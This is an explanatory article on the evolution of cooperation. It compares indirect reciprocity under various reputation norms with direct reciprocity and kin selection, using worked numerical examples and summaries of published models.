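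Using a reputation may also cost something, even if other people produce it for free. Unconditional cooperators are then the free riders, because they never check anyone's reputation. Suppose that checking a recipient costs 0.05 and that 1 per cent of people are bad. Under simple standing, unconditional cooperators save 0.05 per round and lose only about 0.01 by helping bad recipients, so they invade. Under stern judging they lose about 0.06, so discriminators remain slightly ahead. If checking cost 0.1, stern judging would fail as well.

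Such costs can sometimes be stabilizing. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in N-player giving games* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2025) studies players who help anyone after receiving help themselves, and otherwise help only people with good reputations. These players can coexist stably with defectors if b exceeds 2c. In two-player games with b = 5 and c = 1, they make up 75 per cent of the population when tracking this information is free and about 68 per cent when it costs 0.2. The cost keeps out other conditional strategies, which also bear it but gain nothing. But the model gives every other type a permanently bad reputation, and that assumption accounts for much of the stability.

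### Three dilemmas

Unconditional cooperators also leave work to others in another sense: they let discriminators do the refusing. Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, treats this as part of a chain of problems, each created by solving the one before:

- The social dilemma is that defectors earn more than helpers, which reputations solve.
- The scoring dilemma is that refusing a defector damages the refuser's own reputation, which justified defection solves if everyone agrees who is bad.
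- The dilemma of punishment arises when they disagree. An observer who thinks well of the recipient sees a justified refusal as a selfish one.

Okada looked for norms that solve all three under private assessment. The model has an infinite population of discriminators, defectors and unconditional cooperators. Only a few discriminators observe each action, and they don't share their opinions. An observer sees a donor help or refuse a recipient whom the observer considers good or bad. In each of these four situations, the observer can label the donor good, label the donor bad, keep the old label or reverse it, which gives 256 possible assessment rules. Okada tested them all numerically, with execution and assessment errors of 1 per cent each and c = 1.

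| What the donor does | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Label unchanged |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good or unchanged | Good or unchanged |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Good; "unchanged" also works from b = 1.5 | Any response |
| Benefit at which it works | Already at b = 1.2 | From about b = 2 |

Both solutions are generous to donors who help bad recipients, so discriminators who lost their good label by punishing someone can easily regain it. The first is strict with anyone who refuses a good recipient. The second gives good donors the benefit of the doubt when they refuse someone but leaves bad donors bad, and it succeeds from fewer starting mixes of strategies than the first.

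Generosity also allows unconditional cooperators to enter the population. Under the first solution, they coexist stably with discriminators, who remain numerous enough to keep defectors out. Okada suggests that this may explain why unconditional cooperators exist.

The mixture may be very fragile, though. Under simple standing, one of the norms in the first solution, a rough calculation with b = 3, c = 1 and assessment errors of 1 per cent gives about 35 per cent discriminators. A defector then earns only 0.003 less per round than everyone else. Okada's model includes no cost of judging. If judging lowered discriminators' payoff by even 0.0001 per round, their share would settle slightly lower and defectors could enter.

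### Who gains from lying

Even people who report for free may not report truthfully. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) let players pass on opinions in one of four ways: honestly, always favourably, always unfavourably, or with good and bad reversed. At first, at least 80 per cent of the 100 players were honest, and a similar majority followed a cooperative strategy. Each norm had 1,700 runs, with b between 1 and 5 times c. The table shows how many runs sustained some cooperation for 10,000 generations.

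| Norm | Runs in which cooperation survived |
|---|---|
| Simple standing | 96 |
| Shunning | 89 |
| Image scoring | 2 |
| Stern judging | 0 |

Starting with 90 per cent honest and cooperative players made little difference. Lying brought players neither gain nor loss, so the share of honest players drifted at random until reputations became too unreliable to support cooperation.

Honest people make the problem worse by repeating lies they have heard. If a tenth of speakers reverse every verdict, a report that has passed through n speakers is only 0.8ⁿ times as good as a true report at distinguishing good people from bad. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation requires this figure to exceed c/b = 0.2, so a report is too unreliable after eight speakers. If a fifth of speakers lie, it is too unreliable after four. Gossip can therefore bring people into agreement on something false.

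Outside such models, speakers usually care who gets help. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, give the speaker a stake in what happens to the listener, s_L, and in what happens to the person discussed, s_T. A stake is positive for a friend and negative for a rival. When the listener is about to decide whether to help that person, the speaker gains by telling the truth about a cooperator if

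s_T b > s_L c

and by telling the truth about a defector if

s_L c > s_T b

The two conditions are opposites, so a speaker who would be honest about a cooperator would lie about a defector in the same position. A friend of the person discussed says "good" whether that person is a cooperator or a defector, and a rival says "bad" either way. A listener who knows whether the speaker is a friend or a rival therefore learns nothing from the report.

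Wu and colleagues count only the immediate payoffs, however. Under stern judging, a listener who helps a defector loses c and also a reputation worth b, provided that other people know the truth about the defector. The listener therefore loses more than the defector gains (6 against 5 when b = 5 and c = 1). A speaker who cares equally about both does better to be honest, whether they are discussing a defector or a cooperator. But this protects only against isolated lies, because a listener who believes a lie that everyone else also believes suffers no harm by believing it.

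### Keeping reports reliable

Számadó and colleagues name three things that could make honesty advantageous: a shared interest between speaker and listener, a disadvantage to lying, or a way for listeners to check what they hear. The usual models of indirect reciprocity have none of these, because they assume large populations, free communication and partners who never meet again. Smaller communities with lasting relationships may have all three.

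People do seem to check gossip. Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, describe work by Nicole Hess and Edward Hagen showing that people give more credit to gossip from several independent sources and consider the speaker's relationship to the person discussed. As with repeated observations, the majority of several independent sources is wrong less often than a single source, but three people repeating the same rumour are no more reliable than one.

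Competition can also encourage accuracy, as it did for Nakamura and Dieckmann's monitors, who lost clients if their information was poor. But competition among the people who use the information can discourage them from sharing it. *Information exchange in laboratory markets* reports experiments in which players who had to decide whether to trust others shared what they knew less often when sharing cost more or when they were competing with one another.

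## Comparison with direct reciprocity

Unlike indirect reciprocity, direct reciprocity doesn't depend on other people to watch, judge and report honestly, because each person learns how a partner behaves from their own dealings with that partner. Direct reciprocity works only if the two keep meeting, and its basic condition closely resembles the condition q > c/b for indirect reciprocity.

### When tit for tat resists defectors

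Suppose that two players meet repeatedly. In each round both decide at the same time whether to help the other, and after each round they meet again with probability w. They then play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two players who use tit for tat always help each other, so each earns a total of

(b − c)/(1 − w)

A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit for tat therefore resists defectors if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to

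w > c/b

With b = 5 and c = 1, the chance of meeting again, w, must exceed 20 per cent, which means an average of more than 1.25 rounds. The same condition keeps out a player who alternates between refusing and helping, starting with a refusal, whose expected total against tit for tat is (b − wc)/(1 − w²).

In both kinds of reciprocity, refusing to help saves c now but puts a later benefit b at risk. Under direct reciprocity, the donor loses that benefit if the same partner returns, which happens with probability w. Under indirect reciprocity, the donor loses it if the next partner, who can be anyone, knows about the refusal, which happens with probability q. Because w measures how long relationships last and q measures how well people are informed, a community can have a high w and a low q, or the reverse.

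A long enough game is a separate requirement for indirect reciprocity. Brandt and Sigmund analysed both kinds with the same schedule of rounds, except that players under indirect reciprocity change partners every time. Without errors, discriminators who judge by image scoring can resist defectors if

ωq > c/b

A person may have a 5 per cent chance of meeting the same partner again but a 90 per cent chance of meeting someone else, who knows their reputation 40 per cent of the time. Then w is 0.05 and ωq is 0.36, so with b = 5 and c = 1 only indirect reciprocity can keep this person helping.

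### Forgiving mistakes

Tit for tat performs poorly when players make mistakes. If A accidentally fails to help B, B refuses in the next round while A helps, then A refuses while B helps, and so on. If another attempt fails while they are alternating, both players stop helping for good. With w = 0.9 and failures in 5 per cent of attempts, two tit-for-tat players average a payoff of 2.6 per round. Two unconditional cooperators average 3.8, and an unconditional cooperator paired with a tit-for-tat player averages 3.6.

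Generous tit for tat prevents most of these feuds. Its users always return help, and they forgive a refusal with probability

1 − c/(wb)

With w = 0.9, b = 5 and c = 1, players using generous tit for tat forgive 78 per cent of refusals. A player who refuses to help saves 1, but the partner returns with probability 0.9 and then withholds 5 with probability 0.22, so the expected loss is also 1. More forgiveness would make defection profitable. If 5 per cent of attempts to help fail, players who forgive four refusals in five still help each other in 94 per cent of rounds, even in a game that never ends.

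Refusing and helping bring the same payoff against generous tit for tat, so every strategy does equally well against it. Like generous scoring, generous tit for tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not an ESS.

### The same three strategies under both mechanisms

Ordinary tit for tat isn't an ESS either, although Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton claimed in 1981 that it was and Maynard Smith at first accepted this. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out the error in 1984. When players make no mistakes, unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players, so they can spread by drift, and defectors can then invade.

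Brandt and Sigmund drew diagrams of this process for both kinds of reciprocity, with tit for tat as the discriminating strategy of direct reciprocity. Without errors, what happens when a few defectors appear depends on the share of discriminators. In the direct case, defectors die out at once if that share is above c/(wb), and they take over if it is below

(1 − w)c/[w(b − c)]

With w = 0.9, b = 5 and c = 1, these thresholds are 22 and 3 per cent. Between the two, defectors spread at first and then die out, the kind of Pyrrhic victory that Nowak and Sigmund described.

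This middle zone widens as relationships get longer, because a tit-for-tat player loses c to each defector only once. Under image scoring, the zone shrinks as the game gets longer, and it vanishes if the chance of another round is constant. Drift can therefore undermine both mechanisms, but direct reciprocity resists it much better in long games.

Once intended help sometimes fails, the two diagrams look very different. Under direct reciprocity the population goes round in cycles:

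1. Unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat players, who waste help on feuds.
2. Defectors spread by exploiting the unconditional cooperators.
3. Tit-for-tat players recover, because they stop helping defectors after one round.
4. Defectors decline, and unconditional cooperators spread again.

With w = 0.9 and 5 per cent of attempts failing, the population averages 53 per cent unconditional cooperators, 24 per cent defectors and 23 per cent tit-for-tat players over a cycle. If only 1 per cent of attempts fail, defectors average 6 per cent. Under indirect reciprocity, the population settles on the line of mixtures found for image scoring instead of cycling.

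Random shocks can endanger cooperation under direct reciprocity as well as indirect reciprocity. In the direct reciprocity example with 5 per cent failures, defectors take over once the share of tit-for-tat players falls below 4 per cent, and shocks can widen the cycles enough for this to happen.

Standing can help under both direct and indirect reciprocity. In its direct version, contrite tit for tat, a player who has failed to help treats the partner's refusal as fair and doesn't retaliate. Pavlov is a different remedy, in which a player helps if both partners did the same thing in the previous round. It can sustain cooperation in repeated games if b > 2c.

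### Five partners or a hundred

These diagrams treat the two kinds of reciprocity separately, but people can use their own experience and other people's at the same time. In *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues modelled a population of n players in which two randomly chosen players play each round of the game. Each player privately rates every other player as good or bad and helps those they rate as good.

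A player's strategy consists of four probabilities. Three are the chances of thinking well of a stranger, of someone who has just helped, and of someone who has just refused to help. The fourth, λ, is the chance of taking into account how someone treats other players. Players use only direct reciprocity when λ = 0, and respond to a person's latest action toward anyone when λ = 1. They always see correctly what a partner does to them, but misperceive an action in someone else's game with probability ε.

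Each value of λ has at most one strategy of this type that is fully cooperative and a Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0 it is generous tit for tat, which requires w > c/b. At λ = 1 it is generous scoring, which requires

w > c/[b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)]

This looks complicated because w describes a single pair, while the reward for a good reputation can come from anyone. Write ω for the probability that a player has another game with anybody at all. In a large population, the condition is then approximately

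ω(1 − 2ε) > c/b

The factor 1 − 2ε replaces q because it measures how much an observer's opinion depends on what the donor actually did.

Suppose b = 5, c = 1, and each player can expect 20 more games after the present one. A player with 5 possible partners can expect 4 more meetings with each, so w = 0.8, while a player with 100 can expect only 0.2 more with each, so w = 0.17. The table shows how much future help a player can expect to lose by refusing once, if nobody forgives refusals. Helping is better than refusing if this loss is greater than 1.

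| What players take into account | Loss with 5 partners | Loss with 100 partners |
|---|---|---|
| Their own games only | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| All games, with no errors | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| All games, with 10% errors | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| All games, with 45% errors | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Their own games and 1% of other people's, with 10% errors | 4.0 | 1.3 |

Direct reciprocity is enough to sustain cooperation with 5 partners but fails with 100, even though everyone plays just as often. Cooperation then needs information from other people's games. That information can be very sparse. Seeing only 1 per cent of other people's games raises the loss from 0.8 to 1.3, partly because opinions last a long time when observers rarely update them.

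Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, found that indirect reciprocity can afford to forgive more refusals than direct reciprocity if

w < 1 − 2ε

With 5 partners, w is 0.8, so direct and indirect reciprocity do equally well when observers make errors 10 per cent of the time. With 100 partners, indirect reciprocity does better as long as observers make errors less than about 42 per cent of the time.

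Schmid and colleagues also proved that mixing the two sources creates no new opportunities for cooperation. If a strategy with some intermediate λ can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium, then generous tit for tat or generous scoring can too. When errors are rare and neither of these can sustain cooperation, more complicated strategies cannot either.

### Other social dilemmas

Hübner and colleagues also studied games in which the effects of two players' choices don't simply add up, as they do in the donation game. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, two helpers earn 4 each. Suppose some of the benefit is lost when both help, so that they earn only 3 each, and the other payoffs stay the same. By their formula for players who make no errors, the threshold for w under direct reciprocity, which depends on meeting the same partner again, then rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The corresponding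 threshold for ω under indirect reciprocity, which depends on meeting anyone, rises by the same amount.

The strategies themselves are more fragile. If the payoffs differ even slightly from those of the donation game, observers sometimes make errors, and players give any weight to third parties, rules that respond only to a person's last action cannot sustain cooperation. A mutant can earn more by tracking how actions in different pairs are related.

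### Which kind evolves

These results concern populations that already cooperate. Schmid and colleagues also ran simulations with b = 5 and c = 1, in which 50 players copied more successful players and occasionally tried a random strategy. Indirect reciprocity produced more cooperation than direct reciprocity when any two players met only a few times, but less when they met indefinitely, even though observers made no mistakes.

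Direct reciprocity does better than indirect reciprocity in long games because it gets started more easily. The shares below come from Schmid and colleagues' payoff formulas for a large population in which conditional cooperators forgive a third of refusals.

| Chance w of meeting the same partner again | Share of conditional cooperators needed under direct reciprocity | Share needed under indirect reciprocity |
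|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 30% |

Under direct reciprocity, each conditional cooperator has to identify defectors for itself, losing c each time. This loss matters less the longer relationships last. Under indirect reciprocity, everyone soon learns who defects, so the share of discriminators needed to resist defectors doesn't depend on w, the probability of another round. But discriminators who refuse to help defectors look bad to other discriminators. When discriminators make up 30 per cent of the population, they think well of each other only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent when they make up 90 per cent.

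Indirect reciprocity works best when cooperators are already common, and it works less well when players often change strategy at random. Cooperation under indirect reciprocity fell quickly once the population had more than about one such change per generation, while cooperation under direct reciprocity barely fell.

*The Evolution of a Unified Framework of Reciprocity*, a post about this research, leaves open whether every norm needs so many followers. The standing norm probably doesn't, at least when reputations are public and errors are rare. Discriminators who follow it keep their good reputations when they refuse to help defectors, so even a small minority of them can help each other and do better than defectors in a long game.

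In further simulations, players could choose between relying on their own games and taking all games into account:

| Chance w of meeting again | Errors by observers | What most players did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | Defected |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | Cooperated, mostly through indirect reciprocity |
| 0.999 | 1% | Cooperated, mostly through direct reciprocity |

Cooperation could have been stable in all three cases, since w was always above 0.2, but players seldom reached it in the first case. When players experimented more often, they chose indirect reciprocity over a much smaller range. That range vanished in simulations where players saw only 1 per cent of other people's games, because those who used this information then behaved almost like those who ignored it.

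### Adding a third kind of reciprocity

Pal and colleagues extended this framework to generalized reciprocity, in which people treat the next person they meet as the last one treated them. It can sustain cooperation under the same condition as direct reciprocity, w > c/b, but only if players forgive very few refusals. With 50 players, w = 0.9, b = 5 and c = 1, they can forgive only about 7 per cent of refusals, compared with 78 per cent under generous tit for tat.

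Even so, generalized reciprocity greatly reduced cooperation when new strategies appeared rarely. Mutants who passed on the help they received could drift into a population of direct reciprocators, because everyone kept helping. Defectors then exploited these mutants, and the population seldom returned to cooperation. In long games, players used the three kinds of reciprocity about equally often and cooperated much less than when only direct and indirect reciprocity were available.

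When players instead picked a random strategy in about one in ten updates, most of them cooperated through direct reciprocity. The population then always contained some defectors, which probably kept strategies that help too readily from spreading. Pal and colleagues also found no stable mixture of defectors and players who combine generalized with indirect reciprocity, whereas Sasaki and colleagues found one in a model that didn't allow direct reciprocity.

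*Edge-based reputation promotes cooperation in simplicial complexes* (2025) models players who interact in groups as well as pairs, and also finds an advantage for direct experience. Players who relied on direct reputation kept cooperating in all the games studied, while indirect reputation helped only where conditions already favoured cooperation. A blend of the two slowed the spread of defection but worked less well than direct reputation alone. This fits Schmid and colleagues' finding that mixing doesn't make cooperation easier to sustain, although the two models differ in many ways.

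### Memory, errors and language

A tit-for-tat player has to remember the last action of every partner. Righi and Takács argue that this becomes a problem in medium-sized and large populations and that reputations can serve as a substitute. But a player who forms private opinions of everyone has just as many people to remember and many more games to watch. In the example with 100 partners, each player takes part in 20 further games while 990 take place among other players. With 5 partners, only 40 games take place among other players. Reputations save memory mainly if people can ask about someone when they need to know, or if an institution keeps the records.

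Direct reciprocity also avoids the problem of evaders who leave reporting to others, because players get the information they need by taking part. It can still be weakened if remembering takes effort. Brandt and Sigmund describe a model by Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak in which tit-for-tat players get a slightly lower payoff because their strategy is conditional. Defectors nearly always win in an infinite population, but a large finite population can spend most of its time near tit for tat if games are long and mutations are rare.

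The effect of errors depends on who makes them. Schmid and colleagues assumed that players never misjudge their own games, which favours direct reciprocity. If players are equally likely to misperceive their own games and other people's, the condition for direct reciprocity becomes

w > c/[(1 − 2ε)b]

With b = 5 and c = 1, a 10 per cent error rate raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.25. Indirect reciprocity is then possible wherever direct reciprocity is, though direct reciprocity can still evolve more often if the same players meet very many times.

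Under direct reciprocity, a mistake also affects only the two partners. Under indirect reciprocity, it can lead other people to refuse to help someone who deserves it and lose their own reputations. Schmid and colleagues tested the leading eight norms in a population of 50, with observers making errors 5 per cent of the time. When players used only their own experience, neither a lone defector nor a lone unconditional cooperator could invade any of the norms. When players also used information from other people's games, at least one of these mutants could invade each norm.

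Direct reciprocity doesn't need language, since players only have to recognise a partner and remember what happened. Observers can also learn reputations by watching, but without talking to others they would see few of the 990 games in the larger group. Talking also lets defectors hide what they did. Schmid and colleagues modelled this by letting observers mistake refusals for help but never help for a refusal. Players cooperated more and relied more on indirect reciprocity than when errors went both ways, because there were fewer errors overall and nobody who helped got a bad reputation by mistake.

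## Comparison with kin selection

Kin selection needs neither the memory that direct reciprocity depends on nor the talk that spreads reputations. Help between relatives can evolve even if nobody ever returns it, because relatives often inherit the same strategy from a common ancestor. In the 1960s the biologist William Hamilton derived the condition for this, known as Hamilton's rule:

rb > c

Here r is the relatedness of donor and recipient, the probability, above the population average, that they share a strategy through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

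### Counting copies

Suppose that b = 5 and c = 1, that helpers are rare, and that they help 100 of their half-siblings. The helpers lose 100 in total. On average, 25 of the half-siblings have inherited the same strategy, and together they gain 125. The other 75 are no more likely to be helpers than anyone else, so helping them does not make the strategy more common. Helpers therefore have a net gain of 25. If they had helped 100 cousins instead, an average of 12.5 cousins would have shared the strategy and gained 62.5 in total, leaving helpers with a net loss of 37.5.

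The result is the same however common helpers are. Let x be their share of the population, and let each player act once as donor and once as recipient. A player's partner uses the same strategy by descent with probability r, and is otherwise a random member of the population. A helper then receives help with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r, so a helper earns rb − c more than a defector. For half-siblings the payoffs are:

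| Share of the population that helps | Helper's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no one | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half | 2.13 | 1.88 |
| Nearly everyone | 4.00 | 3.75 |

Relatedness turns the defectors' lead of 1 in every row into a lead of 0.25 for helpers, so a single helper can spread through a population of defectors. This requires that costs and benefits add together, as they do in the donation game.

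Hamilton's rule also assumes that help goes to relatives. Lehmann and Keller (2006), in *The evolution of cooperation and altruism*, multiply r by the share of interactions that relatives have with each other. A player who helps half-siblings half of the time and strangers the other half has an effective relatedness of 0.125, which is too low for helping to evolve when b is five times c. Relatives must also not compete mainly with each other, because their shared strategy gains nothing if a brother's extra offspring take the places of a sister's.

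### Relatedness and acquaintance

Nowak and Sigmund compared their condition q > c/b with Hamilton's rule and concluded that in indirect reciprocity "relatedness is replaced by acquaintanceship". The two formulas do look alike for a good reason. Whenever helpers pay c in every meeting, they do better than defectors if

b × (helpers' chance of receiving help − defectors' chance) > c

The three mechanisms create this difference in their own ways:

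| Mechanism | Helpers' chance of receiving help | Defectors' chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection, helpers rare | r | 0 | r |
| Indirect reciprocity, discriminators common, defector exposed | 1 | 1 − q | q |
| Direct reciprocity, tit for tat common, averaged over the game | 1 | 1 − w | w |

Fletcher and Zwick (2004), in *Hamilton's Rule Applied to Reciprocal Altruism*, used David Queller's general version of Hamilton's rule to analyze the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that both kin selection and reciprocity depend on positive assortment, meaning that help goes to helpers more often than it would by chance.

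But the last two rows hold only where nearly everyone already uses the strategy. With q = 0.5 and ten rounds on average, the calculation behind x_min multiplies b by 0.41 if everyone discriminates, but by only 0.04 if one player in ten does. Relatedness does not depend on how common the strategy is, because a helper's relatives are equally likely to share a rare or a common strategy by descent.

With b = 5 and c = 1, all three thresholds are 0.2. Tit for tat can resist defectors if w is above 0.2, and discriminators can if q is above 0.2 and the game lasts long enough. Unconditional helpers of relatives need r to be above 0.2, so helping half-siblings succeeds and helping cousins fails. The mechanisms differ greatly, however, in how common a strategy must be before it does better than defection:

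| Value of w, q or r | Tit for tat (w) | Discriminators under image scoring (q), 10 rounds on average | Helpers of relatives (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | No share is enough | No share is enough | No share is enough |
| 0.25 | 75% | 98% | Any share |
| 0.5 | 25% | 49% | Any share |
| 0.9 | 3% | 27% | Any share |

Kin selection also avoids most of the problems that reputations bring. Helpers cooperate unconditionally with relatives, so unconditional cooperators are no threat to them. Nobody has to watch or report, so nobody can evade that work. Execution errors also leave the threshold unchanged. If a share μe of attempts to help fail, donors save c whenever recipients lose b, so helpers' lead becomes (1 − μe)(rb − c), which is still positive when rb > c. Under simple standing, the same errors raise the minimum b/c to 1/(1 − μe).

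Both mechanisms can be exploited through mistaken identity. Lehmann and Keller give the example of ant queens that enter another colony and get its workers to raise their young. The workers treat every ant in the nest as kin, much as donors treat a disguised defector as someone in good standing. Lehmann and Keller expect such parasites to stay fairly rare, because selection on hosts to recognise them becomes stronger as the parasites spread.

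Indirect reciprocity has the advantage over kin selection where help is inefficient or groups are large. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, Hamilton's rule requires r to exceed 0.67, so kin selection does not favour help even between full siblings (r = 0.5). At the same payoffs, discriminators who know 90 per cent of reputations can resist defectors if there are about seven rounds on average.

Kin selection weakens in large groups because people interact more often with non-relatives (Odouard and Price, 2022, *Tit for Tattling*). Suppose a person has four half-siblings in the group and helps members at random. The average relatedness between helper and recipient is 0.25 in a group of five and about 0.05 in a group of 20. Nowak and Sigmund thought nepotism played a minor economic role compared with reciprocity in human societies, from hunting tribes to nation states.

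### How relatives can start a system of reputation

Kin selection and indirect reciprocity can also work together. Discriminators do badly among defectors because they rarely meet anyone who rewards their help, but relatives could provide the first such meetings. In Nowak and Sigmund's two-round game, everyone knows every reputation and each player acts once in each role per round. The game does not include relatives, but one can add them in a few steps.

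Suppose discriminators are rare and, in each role, a discriminator meets another discriminator with probability r and a defector otherwise. Everyone starts with a good reputation, and nobody makes mistakes.

1. In round one, a discriminator helps whoever it meets and pays c.
2. In the same round, its donor is a discriminator with probability r, so it receives rb on average.
3. In round two, its recipient is a discriminator with probability r. It helps that recipient, which costs rc on average, and refuses defectors, who all became bad in round one.
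4. Its donor in round two is again a discriminator with probability r. The donor helps, because the discriminator's help in round one earned it a good reputation, so it receives another rb.

The total is

rb − c + rb − rc = r(2b − c) − c

The defectors around them earn nothing, since they hardly ever meet a discriminator. Rare discriminators therefore spread if

r > c/(2b − c)

With b = 5 and c = 1, r must exceed 1/9, or about 0.11, so cousins now qualify. A discriminator among cousins earns 0.125 in total, while an unconditional cooperator among cousins loses 0.75 because it helps defectors twice.

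Lower values of r help too. Repeating the calculation for a share x of discriminators gives their lead over defectors as

r(2b − c) + (1 − r)(b − c)x − c

Without relatedness, this is positive only if x exceeds 25 per cent, the threshold Nowak and Sigmund found for two rounds. The threshold falls to 14 per cent when r = 0.05 and to 3 per cent when r = 0.1. A strategy can quite easily reach 3 per cent of a small population by chance.

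Longer games reduce the relatedness that discriminators need by an amount that depends on the norm. The table gives the minimum r for a rare strategy to spread among defectors, again with b = 5 and c = 1.

| Rounds | Unconditional cooperators | Discriminators under image scoring | Discriminators under standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
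| 10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Under image scoring, rounds after the second add almost nothing. Most discriminators meet a defector in round two, refuse to help and get a bad reputation, so even their relatives refuse to help them from then on. Under standing, they keep their good reputation, and discriminators who meet in any later round help each other. Discriminators who use standing can get started in a game of N rounds if r > c/[Nb − (N − 1)c]. In the group of 20 with four half-siblings each, where r is about 0.05, they could just get started in a game of five rounds.

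Relatedness between 0.11 and 0.2 would also make universal defection unstable after a collapse, since a few discriminators could always invade it.

These figures hold only if everyone knows every reputation and relatives meet more often without also competing more. Otherwise, r must be higher. For customs that people copy, the counterpart of r is how much more likely than average two people are to have learned from the same source, such as a parent or teacher.

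Lehmann and Keller reached a similar conclusion for repeated interactions in general in *Synergy, partner choice and frequency dependence*, their reply to critics of their 2006 review. If nobody in a population helps, a first act of help brings none in return, so selection can't favour helping unless the players are related. This result applies to selection alone, without the effects of chance.

### One mechanism or several?

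Biologists disagree about whether indirect reciprocity and kin selection are separate, equally basic mechanisms. Nowak (2006) treats them that way, listing them among five mechanisms with direct reciprocity, network reciprocity, in which helpers survive by forming clusters of neighbours, and group selection, in which groups with more helpers grow and split faster. Helping can evolve on a network if b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours, and in groups if b/c exceeds 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups. If b/c = 5, for example, helping can evolve when players have fewer than five neighbours on average, or when there are more than five groups of up to 20 members.

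The best argument for such a list is that each entry corresponds to something researchers can measure, which can go wrong in its own way. Whether cooperation survives in a village may depend on how often the same people meet, how well they know each other's conduct or how closely they are related. Calling both direct and indirect reciprocity "reciprocity" would hide the fact that a feud between two tit-for-tat players has a different remedy from a disagreement about who is bad.

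Lehmann and Keller group mechanisms by how helping affects the helper's lifetime number of offspring. They call helping cooperation if it raises that number and altruism if it lowers it. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) similarly distinguish direct fitness benefits, which come through the helper's own offspring, from indirect fitness benefits, which come through relatives' offspring. The terms are confusing because indirect reciprocity provides direct fitness benefits. A donor who gives up 1 to earn a reputation that brings 4 in later help ends up with more offspring, even though the help comes from third parties. West and colleagues therefore argue that "reciprocal altruism", Trivers's name for direct reciprocity, is not altruism.

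By this criterion, direct and indirect reciprocity belong together. Lehmann and Keller's conditions for the two have the same form, except that the probability of knowing the partner's reputation replaces the probability of remembering the partner's last move. They conclude that the same kind of selection acts in both, and that only the source of the players' information differs. Network reciprocity instead counts as kin selection, because neighbours on a network usually share a strategy by descent.

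Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths'*, also group the two kinds of reciprocity together, after finding that their payoff matrices were the same. They separate two reasons to defect: the gain from exploiting a helper, and the loss avoided by not helping a defector. In their analysis, reciprocity weakens only the first, whereas kin selection weakens both. This agrees with the finding that help between relatives can spread when rare, but reciprocity cannot.

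The main strength of Lehmann and Keller's approach is that it identifies old explanations presented under new names. They sorted nearly forty influential models into four categories: direct benefits, reciprocity, kin selection and the greenbeard effect. In several cases, researchers had announced a new mechanism when they had found only a new situation in which relatives help each other. In *Various remarks on Lehmann and Keller's article*, Grafen agreed that researchers should interpret their results in Hamilton's terms instead of claiming new mechanisms.

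Their approach also predicts when helping should stop. The strategy gains the same 0.25 from helping a half-sibling in secret as in public, because the return doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the helper. When it helps a stranger in secret, it loses 1 and gains nothing.

Lehmann and Keller's fourth category is the greenbeard effect, in which a gene gives its bearers a visible mark, such as a green beard, and makes them help others with the mark. This cooperation tends to break down when mutants appear that have the mark but don't help. A good reputation is also a mark that attracts help, but a player normally has to help others to get it. Defectors can get it only through errors, lies or a norm that lets them earn it by refusing to help each other.

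Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argue that altruism can evolve without kin selection. They compare a player's payoff from its own behaviour with its payoff from the behaviour of others. Suppose that a helper in a group of five gives up 1 unit to produce 3 units, which all five share equally. The helper gets back only 0.6, a net loss of 0.4. Helping can still spread if the average number of other helpers in the group is higher for helpers than for defectors by more than two thirds. Relatedness, or anything else that brings helpers together, can produce this difference.

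In a 2006 exchange with Lehmann and Keller, two other researchers cited a model in which helping evolves when randomly formed groups reproduce for several generations before they mix. Lehmann and Keller replied that after a few generations many group members descend from the same parents, and they showed that helping could not evolve in the model if relatives never interacted. Their reply answers the point about this model, but not the general argument about assortment.

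Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Rosas (2010) argues in *Beyond inclusive fitness* that Fletcher and Doebeli's approach implies a new concept of altruism, one that includes reciprocity. "Kin selection" also has two meanings. West and colleagues distinguish a narrow sense, which covers only individuals who share ancestors, from a broad one, which covers anyone who shares the gene for helping. The broad sense makes the claim that altruism needs kin selection much easier to defend, but also less informative.

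Meeting the conditions in either scheme does not guarantee that cooperation will last. Lehmann and Keller accepted Robert Boyd's point that reciprocity can meet their conditions without being an evolutionarily stable strategy, and q > c/b in Nowak's list has the same limitation. Researchers still use both schemes. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity* (2023), a study of mothers that nurse each other's calves, starts from Lehmann and Keller's categories, and *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (2023) uses Nowak's five.

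*Pathways to social evolution* (2012) describes a shift away from treating mechanisms as competing explanations, and studies relatedness, responses to other players' behaviour and non-additive payoffs together.

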